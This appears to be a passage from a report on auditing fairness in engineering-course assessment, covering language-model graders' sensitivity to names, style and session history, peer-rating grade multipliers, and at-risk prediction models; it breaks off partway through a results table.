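The averages are tiny. On a 100-mark scale, 0.05 is half a mark. But the name can change a single document's score by much more, enough to matter to a student. Gemini's score for the book extract falls by the equivalent of 3.5 marks, and its score for the exam answer rises by 2.4.

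Popov reports an interval of −0.09 to −0.02 for Gemini's average, which indicates a small penalty for "Chen" on these four documents. If they stand for documents in general, the four differences give an interval of roughly −0.4 to +0.3, so the name could easily have no effect or earn a bonus. Popov's second study, on 90 texts written by language models, added the name Catherine, but none of its registered tests compares Catherine with Sergey, so it doesn't settle whether gender affects the grade.

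Popov also found that the effect of a label on the score depends on how the document reaches the model. When he sent the exam answer through a programming interface, labelling it as Claude's own work raised Claude's score from 3.56 to 4.25. The same text scored 5.57 without the label and 5.58 with it when he sent it through a different set-up, and 4.77 without the label and 4.49 with it when he uploaded it as a file. An auditor should therefore run the test through the same software that handles the coursework.

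No comparable test seems to exist for engineering coursework, and the closest ones examine language models that judge computer code. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) concludes that the main fairness risk is in how these models review code linked to different writing styles or author descriptions. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) changed superficial features of programs in five programming languages without changing what the programs do, and every model it tested was highly susceptible to these changes. In one example, a model rejected an incorrect program but accepted it once the researchers added a cue of authority. Larger models were not reliably better. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also varies one cue at a time, repeats its runs, and recommends reporting this sensitivity alongside accuracy. A programming course therefore can't assume that a language-model grader responds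 only to whether the code works.

### Feedback that changes with the label

A grader can give two students the same mark but different advice. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama) comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. They also gave the models one sentence about the student, such as "The student is female."

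The comments focused more on evidence and argument when the student was described as White. A student described as Hispanic got more corrections of English, and one described as Black got more praise and less criticism. Comments for a student described as female used more words like "love" and "empathy". Tan and colleagues identified the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback for each label. The words for "Black" made up 1.0% of the feedback when the prompt didn't describe the student, and 2.9% when it included that label. For English learners, the share rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. Praise can do harm when it replaces criticism, because a student who is told that her report is powerful, but not that her safety factor is wrong, doesn't know what to fix.

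These percentages slightly overstate the evidence because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback in which they counted them. The instructions also asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which invites a model to use any details provided about the student. Names alone, such as Lakisha or Juan, had smaller and less consistent effects.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models on another 600 school essays. The prompt attributed each essay to John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed one. A program measured how much the comments differed in meaning. Stated gender changed the feedback of GPT-5 mini slightly (d = 0.20), of GPT-4o mini moderately (0.62) and of the small model Llama-3-8B greatly (1.19). It made no detectable difference for DeepSeek-R1, a smaller DeepSeek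 model or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The name, pronoun and school changed together, so the test can't show which of them affected the three models' feedback.

To check for noise, Du and colleagues asked for feedback on 300 unchanged essays a second time, and the measured shift was at most 0.0003 for any model. Stated gender produced shifts of 0.007 to 0.030 in the three models where it had an effect.

Measuring the distance in meaning between two sets of feedback can show that they differ, but not whether one is worse. Du and colleagues therefore also read examples. They found more comments that left the choice to the student when the cues were male, and more that gave orders when the cues were female. A department can make the same check by asking two lecturers to rate pairs of comments without telling them which name was on the work.

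### The same content in a different style

Style-swap tests keep the content and change the way the student writes. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* reports one that covers programming. The researchers wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They then rewrote every answer with grammar and spelling errors, in slang, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked all the versions out of 10, under instructions not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English. The essays lost marks anyway:

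| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |

Programming answers lost almost nothing, 0.15 at most. In mathematics, only Qwen's penalty of 0.40 for non-native phrasing was statistically significant. After a Holm correction for the 18 comparisons, that penalty and Qwen's penalty for grammar in essays are no longer significant, but the other five essay penalties still are.

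The programming results are only partly reassuring. All the answers were good, scoring at least 7 out of 10 in the researchers' own marking, and a model can recognise a correct solution whatever English surrounds it. Style can affect the mark more when an answer is half right and the grader must decide how much credit to give. For the essays, no one outside the team marked the slang versions blind or checked that they were as well argued as the originals, so human markers might have taken off just as many marks as the model did.

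A design report is closer to an essay than to a Python exercise, so a department should expect penalties of this kind until its own test shows otherwise. It can test this by having an editor rewrite real reports in English that is either more or less standard than the original, and having an engineer confirm that the technical content is unchanged.

Dialect tests need to compare more than two varieties of a language. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji, who wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four varieties of English. Ten open-weight models assessed the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Earlier work had compared only standard American English with African American English,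 so it was unclear whether models were responding to race or to a dialect's low prestige. Abdullah and Orji added two Nigerian varieties, one standard and one not, to distinguish between these explanations. The same design would work for testing whether a language-model grader marks work differently depending on its dialect.

### When style should count

Engineers have to write clearly, so a course may reasonably give marks for it. A penalty for style is fair if the criteria include writing, students know this, and the penalty stays within the marks for writing. For example, if 10 of the design brief's 100 marks are for communication, the grader can fairly deduct two of them from the informal version of a report. Deducting another five for stress analysis would be an error, because the analysis is the same in both versions. To check for this, the auditor needs a separate mark for each criterion,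 which most language-model graders can give.

Clear writing is also different from standard English. "The beam is deflect 4 mm under the both loads" has two grammatical errors, but it tells the reader more than "The deflection was acceptable", which omits the number. Llama may be treating nonstandard English as unclear writing, since its penalty for non-native phrasing was more than twice its penalty for grammar and spelling errors. This would be fair only if the non-native versions were much harder to understand, which the researchers didn't measure. An auditor could test this by having engineers read one version each and answer questions about the design. If both groups of readers do equally well, the versions are equally clear.

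### Earlier work in the same session

If a lecturer pastes reports one after another into the same chat, the model receives each new report along with all the earlier ones and the grades it gave them, which can also change the mark. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* tests this effect on 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. Grok-4.1-Fast graded the reports separately, then in one session in alphabetical order of file name, and then in reverse order, three times each way.

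Grades given with history differed significantly from grades given without it (p < 0.001), while grades given in alphabetical and reverse order did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.151). History also changed how the reports ranked. The researchers measured how consistently two rounds of grading ranked the reports, where 1 is perfect consistency. Repeated rounds without history, on the full set of 180 reports, scored at least 0.67. Consistency was only 0.37 between separate and alphabetical grading and 0.51 between separate and reverse grading, even though averaging three runs should have made the grades more consistent.

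The study also suggests that history makes grades less accurate, but the evidence is weak. Of the reports that teaching assistants had graded B or below, Grok placed 42% in its bottom fifth without history, and 33% and 25% with history. Those percentages are consistent with five, four and three reports out of 12.

The study has no data on gender or ethnicity, but session history could easily produce a gap between groups. File names often start with surnames, so alphabetical order puts some groups of names early and others late. Sorting by submission time would put students who finish work at midnight near the end. Grading each report in its own session removes the problem.

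Separate sessions matter just as much in a name-swap test. If both copies of a report go into one chat, the model can repeat its first mark for the second, which would hide a bias. It may also infer the purpose of the test. Warr and her colleagues found sequence effects suggesting that ChatGPT was inferring what the user wanted and adapting its responses.

### What anonymising removes

Names, student numbers and stated groups are explicit cues, and software can remove them before the work reaches the grader. They can appear beyond the cover page. To anonymise two sets of computer-science exams, Habibullah and colleagues removed names, identifiers and email addresses from the code, the notes around it, the program outputs and the file metadata. A CAD file or a spreadsheet may also store its author's name. Popov recommends scrambling the metadata before any analysis, and replacing the file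 name with a random code does part of this.

The grading tool may add cues of its own. Education Week (2026) reports a researcher's concern that nobody knows what student information these tools receive through learning platforms, which may hold data on students' backgrounds. The department should ask the supplier for the exact text that goes to the model with each report, and the supplier should remove any student name or group from it. This takes almost no effort and removes nothing relevant to the mark, so the department need not wait for a test to find bias. It also won't hinder later audits, because the registrar can still link the codes to groups.

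Anonymising a student's work does not change the writing, and both style and content can still hint at who wrote it. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* warns that removing demographic labels is not enough, because gender also shows in several features of style. Mishra (2024), in *genai is racist period*, reports on two copies of a student's text that differed in one word, and the copy in which the writer warmed up to classical music scored higher than the one that mentioned rap music. Du and colleagues swapped gendered words in essays, such as "cowboys" and "cowgirls", and found that feedback from all six models shifted when male words became female, but not when female words became male. Part of that shift may not reflect bias, since comments on an essay about cowgirls will mention cowgirls.

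Some cues to a student's identity can't be removed without damaging the work. A report on a cycle helmet that fits over a hijab suggests something about its author, but the helmet is the design being graded. For cues like these, and for writing style, the department has to test the grader and have people check its marks.

### How far the results carry

Many of these experiments use prompts that no university would send, such as one stating that "a Black student in Mrs. Jones' class" wrote the report. A strong reaction to that statement is weak evidence of how a model would grade when given only a code and a PDF. Tests with explicit labels show what a model could do if it received such information. To estimate what is happening on a course, the auditor has to use the course's own reports, criteria and software, and vary only the cues that the grader actually receives.

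A name-swap test, like a comparison with human marks, needs repeating when the model or the instructions change. In Baldwin's test, GPT-3.5 had a two-to-one preference that did not clearly appear in GPT-4, and most of the models in the feedback studies are now well behind current ones. A department that keeps its set of swapped reports can repeat the test cheaply. Testing 120 reports with two names and five runs each takes 1,200 calls. Popov's 10,944 calls, on documents of up to about 2,900 words, cost him around $36.

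## Checking teammates' ratings and the marks computed from them

Students on the design course have spent a term together before they rate one another, so a name-swap test doesn't work on real teammates. An audit of peer ratings has to start from the ratings students gave and, where one exists, another record of who did the work.

### How ratings become marks

Engineering courses have calculated individual marks from teammates' ratings for decades. Kaufman, Felder and Fuller (2000), in *Accounting for Individual Effort in Cooperative Learning Teams*, described a system in two chemical engineering courses that multiplied the team's project grade by each member's weighting factor. The best-known tool now is CATME, *The Comprehensive Assessment of Team Member Effectiveness*. Its developers, Ohland, Loughry and colleagues (2012), reported in a paper of the same name that more than 120,000 students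 had already used it.

In CATME, students rate themselves and each teammate from 1 to 5 in five areas: contributing to the work, having relevant knowledge and skills, interacting with teammates, expecting quality, and keeping the team on track. The multiplier, called a grade adjustment factor in CATME, is the member's average rating divided by the team's average, as on the design course.

CATME calculates one multiplier with self-ratings and one without, and the instructor decides which to use, if either. Courses often add limits. *Peer Evaluation of Teamwork Activities in Undergraduate Engineering Design* (Huang, Wordley and Pearson, 2017) describes a second-year Monash University course where the multiplier could add at most 10% of the team's mark but could subtract any amount. The instructor also adjusted multipliers after reading students' comments, and one student who had taken no part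 got zero. A computing course at Simon Fraser University keeps its multiplier between 85% and 115%, according to the university's *Project Weighting*.

Suppose a student's average rating is 3% below her team's average and the team mark is 80. Her multiplier is 0.97, so her mark is 77.6, which is 2.4 below the team mark. The formula passes on any prejudice in the ratings, even though it doesn't use gender or ethnicity and adds no prejudice of its own. She loses the same 2.4 marks whether she missed meetings or her teammates undervalued her.

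The multipliers in a team average 1, so marks that one student loses go to the others. Suppose five students with a team mark of 80 all deserve a 4.0 rating, but four of them rate the fifth, a woman, 3.88. The team's average rating falls to 3.976, so she gets 78.1 and each of her teammates gets 80.5. She ends up 2.4 marks behind them because she lost 1.9 and they each gained 0.5.

The formula can also create a gap when nobody is prejudiced. If the course leaves out self-ratings, a harsh rater lowers everyone's average except her own. Suppose four members of a team give everybody 4 and the fifth gives everybody 3. If the team mark is 80, the harsh rater gets 84.2 and the others get 78.9. So if one group of students rates more generously than another, it will lose marks to the other group.

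Including self-ratings solves this problem if people are as strict with themselves as with others, but often they aren't. *Bias in First-Year Engineering Student Peer Evaluations* (Wittie, Bennett and colleagues, 2021) found that 160 students rated themselves about 8% higher than they rated others, with no difference between men and women. But *Evaluation of Bias in Peer Assessment in Higher Education* (Stonewall, Dorneich and Rongerude, 2024) cites studies in which women underrated themselves and men overrated themselves. An auditor should compute the marks with and without self-ratings and compare the gaps between groups.

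### Setting up the audit

The auditor needs every individual rating, with coded identities for the rater, the person rated (the ratee) and the team. Averages and multipliers are not enough, because they hide who gave which rating. For the rating R that one student gives another, the model is:

R = a + b × W + c × V + d × W × V + e × C + team + rater + ratee + noise

Here W is 1 if the ratee is a woman, V is 1 if the rater is a woman, and C is an independent measure of the ratee's contribution. The coefficient b is the gap in men's ratings between women and men who contributed equally, and b + d is the same gap in women's ratings. The terms for team, rater and ratee account for friendly teams, harsh raters and strong students. Without them, the model would treat four ratings of one student as ratings of four unrelated students. The same equation works for ethnicity or first language.

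The value of d is useful even without a measure of contribution. Women and men in a mixed team rate the same people, so if the women did less, both groups' ratings should show it. If only the men rate women lower, a difference in work is an unlikely explanation, though still a possible one because a student may behave differently towards different teammates. But d doesn't show which ratings are wrong, because women might be overrating women. It is also zero if everyone shares the same prejudice.

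Estimating d also requires teams in which women can rate other women, so the design course can't spread its 20 women one to a team. With ten teams of two women and three men, each team would supply two ratings of women by women, and six each of men by women, women by men and men by men. Many departments already avoid placing one woman on a team of men, for the sake of her experience. A chemical engineering guide from the University of Washington recommends CATME's "Don't Outnumber" setting for this purpose.

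Contribution is easiest to measure in software projects, which keep a record of every change. *TRACE* (Yu and Zagula, 2025) describes a system that estimates each student's share from code changes, authorship of the final code and activity on the team's issue tracker. In a trial with 20 students in five teams, its grades correlated with the instructor's at 0.91. By default, though, 60% of each grade is a project quality score that teammates share, so the correlation doesn't show that the system divided credit correctly. The trial didn't compare groups of students.

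Code records also miss some kinds of work, such as design ideas, presentations and keeping a team together, which Yu and Zagula list. They also warn that students with weaker English may get lower documentation scores. Stonewall and colleagues cite a study of engineering teams in which men got more of the technical roles and women more of the secretarial ones. Where that happens, counting code will undervalue the women's work, and the audit could mistake teammates' fair ratings of them for favouritism. A mechanical design course could combine several sources of evidence, such as the edit history of drawings and reports, workshop logs, and a ten-minute oral exam on who did what.

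Peer ratings are noisy, which limits what an audit of one course can detect. In a trial with 86 students, Ohland and colleagues separated the variation in CATME ratings by source. For contributing to the team's work, 37% of the variation came from the student being rated, 31% from how harsh or generous the rater was, and the rest from the particular pairing and chance. For expecting quality, only 9% came from the student being rated and 60% from the rater. The contribution rating is therefore the best place to start an audit.

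With that much noise, one year of data from the design course would be enough to reliably detect a gap between women and men of about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, which is six marks on a team mark of 80. Detecting a 3% gap would take data on about 125 women, or more than six years of students.

Finally, the auditor should compare the groups' marks before and after any caps and manual changes. A cap on gains with no limit on losses lowers only the marks of highly rated students, who may be more common in one group. An instructor's manual changes can also remove or add bias.

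### Lower ratings for women at Iowa State

Researchers at three American universities have looked for gaps in large sets of peer ratings, and their answers disagree. At Iowa State University, Stonewall and colleagues analysed 22,510 ratings of 3,885 students in 115 classes between 2013 and 2018. Only 889 of the students were in engineering, and the paper gives no separate results for them. The classes used fixed-sum ratings, in which each student divides a set number of points among teammates. The usual allowance was 10 points per teammate, with none for oneself. The average ratings were:

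| Rater | Points to men | Points to women |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Women | 10.2 | 10.2 |

Men rated women 3% lower than they rated other men, the same gap as in the example above. The women had higher grade averages than the men, 3.14 against 2.93, so weaker academic performance doesn't explain their lower ratings. But a grade average is weak evidence of who did the work on a particular project.

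White students gave an average of 10.1 points to White teammates and 9.6 to teammates of colour, and students of colour gave the same averages. Comparing the two groups of raters therefore cannot show whether they shared a prejudice or the contributions really differed. Students of colour also had lower grade averages than White students, which the researchers link partly to longer hours of paid work and weaker schools.

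The analysis treats all 22,510 ratings as independent, although each student received about six and ratings of the same person tend to agree. The harshest correction for this, counting each student only once, would cut the test statistic for the overall gender gap from 23.7 to about 4.1, which is still barely significant. That correction wouldn't account for ratings that share a rater or a team.

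The size of the overall effect is also doubtful. Men received 10.1 points on average and women 9.8, which the paper reports as a Cohen's d of 0.38. That figure depends on a standard deviation of 0.8, but the standard deviations in the breakdown by rater and ratee are 1.6 to 1.8, which would make d about 0.18. The smaller standard deviation may be for each student's average rating instead of single ratings, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

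The averages are also hard to explain. If every student had given 10 points per teammate, the average given by both men and women would have been 10. The paper reports 9.7 for men and 10.2 for women. Some instructors used other totals, which the researchers rescaled, and some students may have left points unused. Without knowing why the averages differ from 10, a reader can't tell whether the cause also affected the gender gap.

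### Higher ratings for women at Michigan

*Examining Engineering Students' Gender and Racial Effects in College Course Team Peer Assessment* (Li, Fowler and Mills, 2024), a University of Michigan study, analyzed peer ratings from 1,701 engineering students in 507 teams. Students rated one another on eight statements, each on a nine-point scale, halfway through their courses and again at the end. The study used a multilevel model to account for the clustering of ratings by student, team and course. Because the model included the gender and race of both rater and ratee, this study comes closest to the audit described above, though it has no measure of contribution.

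Women averaged 7.55 and men 7.35. White students averaged 7.50 and Asian students 7.34. Black, Hispanic, Native American and Hawaiian students, whom the researchers combined because their numbers were small, averaged 7.28. If a course had turned these ratings into multipliers and applied them to a team mark of 80, women would have received about two marks more than men on average, and White students about two marks more than the combined group.

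The rater's gender made no significant difference to the average rating given, but the rater's race did. White students rated teammates 0.14 points lower than Asian students did and 0.24 points lower than the combined group did. When a course leaves out self-ratings, these lower ratings slightly raise White students' own multipliers.

Li and colleagues also found that White raters gave Asian men lower ratings than they gave White men. Asian men got higher ratings from Asian men and from men in the combined group than from White men. This may be bias, but White men also rated other White men more harshly than men in the combined group did, so general harshness explains part of the pattern. They compared many small subgroups, so some differences will reach significance by chance.

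A second paper on the same students, *Examining the Impact of Social Identities on Engineering College Students' Contributions to Teams* (Li, Fowler and Mills, 2024), looks at four of the statements separately. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men for listening and 0.10 higher for effort. For offering ideas, White students scored about 0.11 higher than the other two groups, and domestic students scored 0.16 higher than international students. The only significant difference in how far the team used a student's ideas was that women in the combined group scored lower than White women.

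Each of these models holds a student's other ratings constant, so the results show how men's and women's rating profiles differ, not whether one group was rated higher overall. A woman scored higher for effort than a man with the same ratings on everything else. The models also leave out who did the rating, so they can't show whether male and female raters saw the same profile. The pattern could come from a stereotype of women as hard-working listeners or from women actually working hard and listening.

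### More points for women in majority-male teams

In *Investigating Gender Bias in Peer Evaluation within First-Year Engineering Teams*, Wang and Ranjbar (2026) compared two rating formats on the same 2,963 first-year engineering students at a large university in the Midwest. In autumn 2023 and autumn 2024, the students rated each team member's behaviour on 12 statements and divided a pool of 25 points per member among the team, including themselves.

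Women and men received nearly equal behaviour ratings. Women scored slightly higher on most statements, but only three of 22 comparisons were significant, and none would remain so after correction for multiple testing. The points were also close overall, but in majority-male teams women averaged 27.7 points in both years and men 24.9. Wang and Ranjbar call this gap a "Minority Premium".

The course's 262 majority-male teams in 2023 included only 18 women, and its 276 in 2024 included only 48, so at least 244 teams in 2023 and 228 in 2024 had no women. The points in an all-male team always average 25, whatever the members think of one another. The men's average of 24.9 therefore mostly reflects this fixed average and is weak evidence of how men were rated in teams with women.

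This flaw makes the gap look smaller than it is. If one woman in a team of four gets 27.7 points, her three teammates must average 24.1, which is 3.6 points less. On a team mark of 80, she would get 88.7 and they would get about 77. The gap was also almost identical in the two years, at 2.86 and 2.83. Only the second year's gap was significant on its own (p = 0.012), but combining the years gives a p-value of roughly 0.003, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

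The cause of the gap is much less clear. The course rarely puts women in majority-male teams, so it may have had unusual reasons when it did, and Wang and Ranjbar don't explain how these 66 women came to be there. The women may also have done more of the work. Wang and Ranjbar argue against this because the behaviour ratings were nearly equal, and conclude that splitting points invites demographic bias. But the behaviour ratings averaged about 4.4 out of 5, which leaves little room to reward an outstanding teammate. In 2024, women in these teams also scored higher than men on all four groups of behaviour statements, though not significantly.

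### Why the findings disagree

The gaps are easier to compare as marks. This table shows how far women would finish ahead of men (+) or behind them (−) if each course had applied its ratings to a team mark of 80:

| Study | Rating format | Gap in marks |
|---|---|---|
| Stonewall and colleagues | Points split among teammates | −2.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Nine-point scale | +2.2 |
| Wang and Ranjbar, all teams | Five-point scale | about +1 |
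| Wang and Ranjbar, majority-male teams | Points split, including a share for oneself | about +9 |

The two sets of fixed-sum ratings gave the largest gaps in opposite directions, so format alone can't explain the disagreement. But in a fixed-sum rating, a student's points also depend on her teammates, because a weak teammate leaves more points for everyone else. An average across many teams therefore reflects both opinions of the student and the strength of her teammates. Leaving out the student's own share, as at Iowa State, changes the totals again.

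The students also differed. Most of the Iowa State students took subjects other than engineering, and about half were women. Women made up 30% of the students at Michigan and about 21% in Wang and Ranjbar's course. Where few women choose a subject, those who do may be unusually committed, which would raise their ratings without any favouritism. None of the three studies can test this.

Differences in statistical method matter less than they might seem to, because treating ratings as independent overstates the certainty of a result but wouldn't normally turn a gap in women's favour into one against them. A multilevel analysis of the Iowa State data would give better confidence intervals, but men would probably still rate women lower than they rate men.

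The largest problem is that none of the three studies measured what each student contributed. Stonewall and colleagues cite a study of general-education classes that measured this. Women did more of the work in team activities but got the same ratings as men, so an audit of the ratings alone would have found no gender gap. Students of colour in those classes offered as many answers and suggestions as their classmates but got lower ratings in three of the four areas assessed. Michigan's women could also have earned a larger lead than they got.

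A department therefore can't apply a correction from any of these studies to its own courses. Adding 3% to women's ratings because of the Iowa State result would widen the gap in a course like Michigan's. The department needs its own ratings and, if possible, its own record of the work.

### Splitting points or rating behaviour

Fixed-sum ratings are quick, make students choose between teammates, and produce a number that goes straight into a formula. Ohland and colleagues object that these ratings don't show students which behaviour matters, and that forcing people to rank teammates can damage a team or lead it to agree on equal scores. CATME instead uses a behaviour-anchored scale, which describes what a poor, a satisfactory and an excellent team member does in each of its five areas. The University of Queensland's *Peer Evaluation Adjustment Factor and Moderation Overview (Ultra)* shows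 that Buddycheck, a similar tool, lets a course use either a rating scale or a division of 100 marks.

When ratings are tied to descriptions of behaviour, an auditor can check them. A student who got a low score for missing meetings can show the attendance record, but a student given only 22 points out of 25 has no obvious way to dispute it. Descriptions may also make raters more consistent, though Ohland and colleagues call the research on this mixed, and they didn't test whether the format reduces gaps between groups. Wang and Ranjbar's near-equal behaviour ratings are encouraging, but they come from one course, and their form used statements about behaviour without CATME's descriptions of each level.

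A weakness of behaviour scales is that students rate nearly everybody highly. CATME's designers meant 3 to be satisfactory, but the average across their studies was about 4.2. At that average, no multiplier can exceed 1.19, and most will be close to 1. This limits the harm a prejudiced rating can do, but it also limits the reward for a student who did half the project. If women take on extra work more often than men, they will get too little credit for it when students rate everyone 4 or 5.

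Raters' general impressions of a teammate also influence how they rate that teammate in each area. Ohland and colleagues cite a review of workplace ratings in which this effect inflated the correlations between areas by 63%. Ratings in five areas from a teammate who dislikes a student are therefore not five independent pieces of evidence against her.

Teammates still compete for marks when the rating format changes. CATME divides by the team's average, so a higher rating for one student lowers the others' marks even when the ratings have no fixed total. Behaviour-anchored ratings are still the better default, because instructors can explain and check them, and because small multipliers do less harm when they are wrong. Limiting adjustments to about 10% in either direction would keep that advantage and prevent the ratings from shifting a whole grade from one student to another. An instructor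 can then use evidence beyond the ratings to deal with the rare student who did nothing.

### Automated checks

Rating tools already look for suspicious patterns. CATME flags seven, including teams that seem to have split into cliques, students with very low or very high ratings, and students who rate themselves high and everyone else low. Buddycheck has similar flags. Victoria University's *Key Takeaways* describes one for overconfidence, which appears when students rate themselves at least a point above their teammates' average rating of them.

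These flags are designed to detect conflict and dishonesty, not bias between groups. If four men all rate a woman slightly too low, their ratings agree, so they show no sign of a clique or a personal dispute. If they rate her much too low, the software may flag her as a poor performer, and an instructor who trusts that flag will add to the harm. The flags are more useful as a reason to read the comments and talk to the team.

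No tool could reliably detect a small bias in a single team. Given the noise in Ohland and colleagues' contribution ratings, the average of four ratings is typically off by about 0.24 points, while a 3% bias amounts to about 0.12 points. Software could find such a bias only by combining ratings from many teams, as the audit does. Even then, it would show that the course has a problem but not which students lost marks.

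Automated checks on written comments have developed more slowly. Wang and Ranjbar collected students' comments on their teammates in 2024 and plan to analyse them with language-processing software, but they haven't reported results. No study seems to have tested whether software can detect group bias in engineering students' peer ratings or comments. A fair test would need comments that trained readers had judged without knowing the student's group. It would also need to check that the software doesn't mistake blunt English from students writing in a second language for bias.

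A department can test its raters more directly with a practice exercise. CATME has one in which students rate four fictitious team members from written descriptions and then compare their ratings with those of experts. A department could write its own version and assign the names at random, so that half the class reads about Emily's missed deadline and half about James's. Every student would rate two profiles with women's names and two with men's.

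This is the name-swap test again, with students in place of the language model. If ratings of the same profile vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a test with 120 students could detect an average bias of about 4%, and one with two years of students could detect a bias of 3%. Students may rate invented people more carefully than a teammate who has annoyed them, so finding no bias here wouldn't show that their real ratings are unbiased. Finding bias would be strong evidence that the marks these students give their teammates need checking.

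## Auditing predictions made from clicks and coursework

Unlike teammates, who have met the student they rate, an at-risk model uses only her recorded activity on the learning platform and the grades the university already holds. An audit therefore starts with how that activity is converted into numbers, because the model can't correct numbers that describe her inaccurately.

### From a click to a flag

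A learning platform stores what *Does time-on-task matter?* (2015) calls event streams, which are timed lists of what each account did. Software condenses these lists into features, the numbers that a model takes as input. Each of the common features can misread somebody:

| Feature | What the log records | Students it can misread |
|---|---|---|
| Logins or active days | When each account signed in | Those who download everything at once, or study at a teammate's screen |
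| Time on page | The gap between one click and the next | Those who read offline, or leave a page open during a shift at work |
| Late submissions | Upload time against the deadline | Those who wait for a shared computer, or have an extension the platform doesn't know about |
| Forum posts | How many, and how long | Those who ask their questions in the workshop |

Time on page involves the most guesswork because the log records when a student opened a page but not when she stopped reading it. A 40-minute gap between log entries could be careful study or a phone call.

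The model then turns the features into a risk. Here is an invented one, covering two weeks of the design course:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 0.5 − 0.3 × active days + 0.8 × late submissions

A student who works evenings downloads all the files on one Sunday and hands in one exercise late. Her z is 1.0, which gives a risk of 73%. If she had opened the same files on six different days, her z would be −0.5 and her risk 38%. With a cut-off of 40%, the model flags her only in the first case, though she reads the same pages in both. The weight on active days is wrong for her, though it may be right on average, since many students who rarely log in are doing little work.

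Converting a predicted risk into a flag discards information. Some colleges flag a fixed share of students instead of everyone above a given risk. McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, rebuilt the early warning system of Centennial College in Ontario, which ranks new students by their predicted chance of completing. The system labels the bottom 23% High Risk, the next 27% Medium Risk and the rest Low Risk. Even if only 10% of students were going to drop out, it would still label 23% High Risk. The Medium tier covers predicted chances of completing from 41% to 80%, so an adviser sees the same label for a student who will probably finish and one who probably won't.

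Researchers disagree about whether logs measure engagement. Motz, Quick and colleagues (2019), in *The validity and utility of activity logs*, found that in many courses, engagement scores modelled from logs predicted performance about as well as instructors' ratings of engagement, provided the model was tuned to each course. *Exploring the Potential of LMS Log Data* compared logs with a survey and found no significant link between the logs and students' reports of how they thought and felt about the course. Both findings can be right, because clicks may help predict a mark without showing whether a student was paying attention. Times Higher Education's *Tracking student engagement data ‘complex and contested’* reports on research by Elva Retnawati, who argues that participation data omit offline study and learning from peers.

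The harm grows when a system treats low activity as a sign of something worse, such as cheating. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) used eight weeks of platform activity to predict which of 52 students would fall into a high-risk group for cheating in the final exam. Students in this group had viewed fewer course pages and videos. All 13 students who scored 80 or above were among the 23 in the group. Some of them may have cheated and others may have learned the material from a textbook, but no one can tell which from the platform's log. The paper calls the features proxies and warns that the prediction is not evidence of misconduct.

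### Running the audit

1. Divide the data by student, so that nobody has records in both the training data and the test data.
2. Run the model on the test students.
3. For each group, compute the error rates at the cut-off that tutors use, the calibration, and the AUC, with confidence intervals.
4. Test the gaps by shuffling group labels among students, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Repeat for each course and each year.

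Dividing the data by student matters because one student can supply hundreds of records. If half of her quiz answers are in the training data, the model has already learned from her, and its predictions for the other half will look better than they would for a new student. Dividing by year as well is closer to real use, since the department wants predictions about next year's students.

A harder test is to leave a whole course or school out of the training data and predict results for its students. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) applied this test to seven public datasets and measured how much of the variation in results a model explained. On the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset, a public set of records from a British distance-learning university, the share fell only from 47% to 41% when the test students came from cohorts outside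 the training data. On the UCI Student dataset, it fell from 24% to below zero when they came from an unseen school, meaning that the model did worse than predicting the average for everyone. A gap between groups measured at the training school would therefore be weak evidence about the gap at the unseen one.

For the third step, *Toward Reliable Estimation of Algorithmic Bias for Minority Groups* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) recommends at least two metrics, which an at-risk model needs because AUC and ABROCA measure only ranking. In the fourth step, the auditor has to keep each student's records together when shuffling. Shuffling quiz answers individually would treat 100 answers from one student as evidence from 100 students, and gaps due to chance would look significant.

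Many universities buy these models from vendors and cannot inspect them. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, describe colleges that see the scores but not how the vendor chose the features, what data it trained on or what target it optimised. A department can still carry out the third and fourth steps if it has students' scores, groups and outcomes. But it has to ask the vendor which students' records were used for training, or wait for a new cohort whose records the vendor can't have used.

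### Four models that predict the next answer

The most thorough recent audit concerns knowledge tracing, which predicts from a student's past answers whether she will get the next question right. Online practice systems use these predictions to decide what to assign her next and when she has mastered a topic. Knowledge tracing uses the same kind of data as predicting whether she will fail a course and raises the same questions, though the task is different.

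In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained four deep neural network models. DKT processes a student's answers in order and updates a running summary. DKVMN keeps a separate memory for each concept, and SAKT picks out the past answers most relevant to the next question. AKT is similar to SAKT but also estimates how hard each question is.

They used two datasets. Eedi has 15.9 million answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions from 118,971 pupils, and marks some as eligible for free school meals or the pupil premium, an English payment to schools for disadvantaged pupils. The Open University data supplied 166,875 marked submissions from 19,822 students. Because nearly all of these earned a pass, the researchers counted a submission as right only if it scored at least 70. They held back a fifth of the students in each dataset for testing, and these were the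 main results:

| Model | AUC, Eedi | ABROCA for poorer pupils, Eedi | AUC, Open University | ABROCA for women, Open University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.840 | 0.018 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.841 | 0.018 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.839 | 0.015 |
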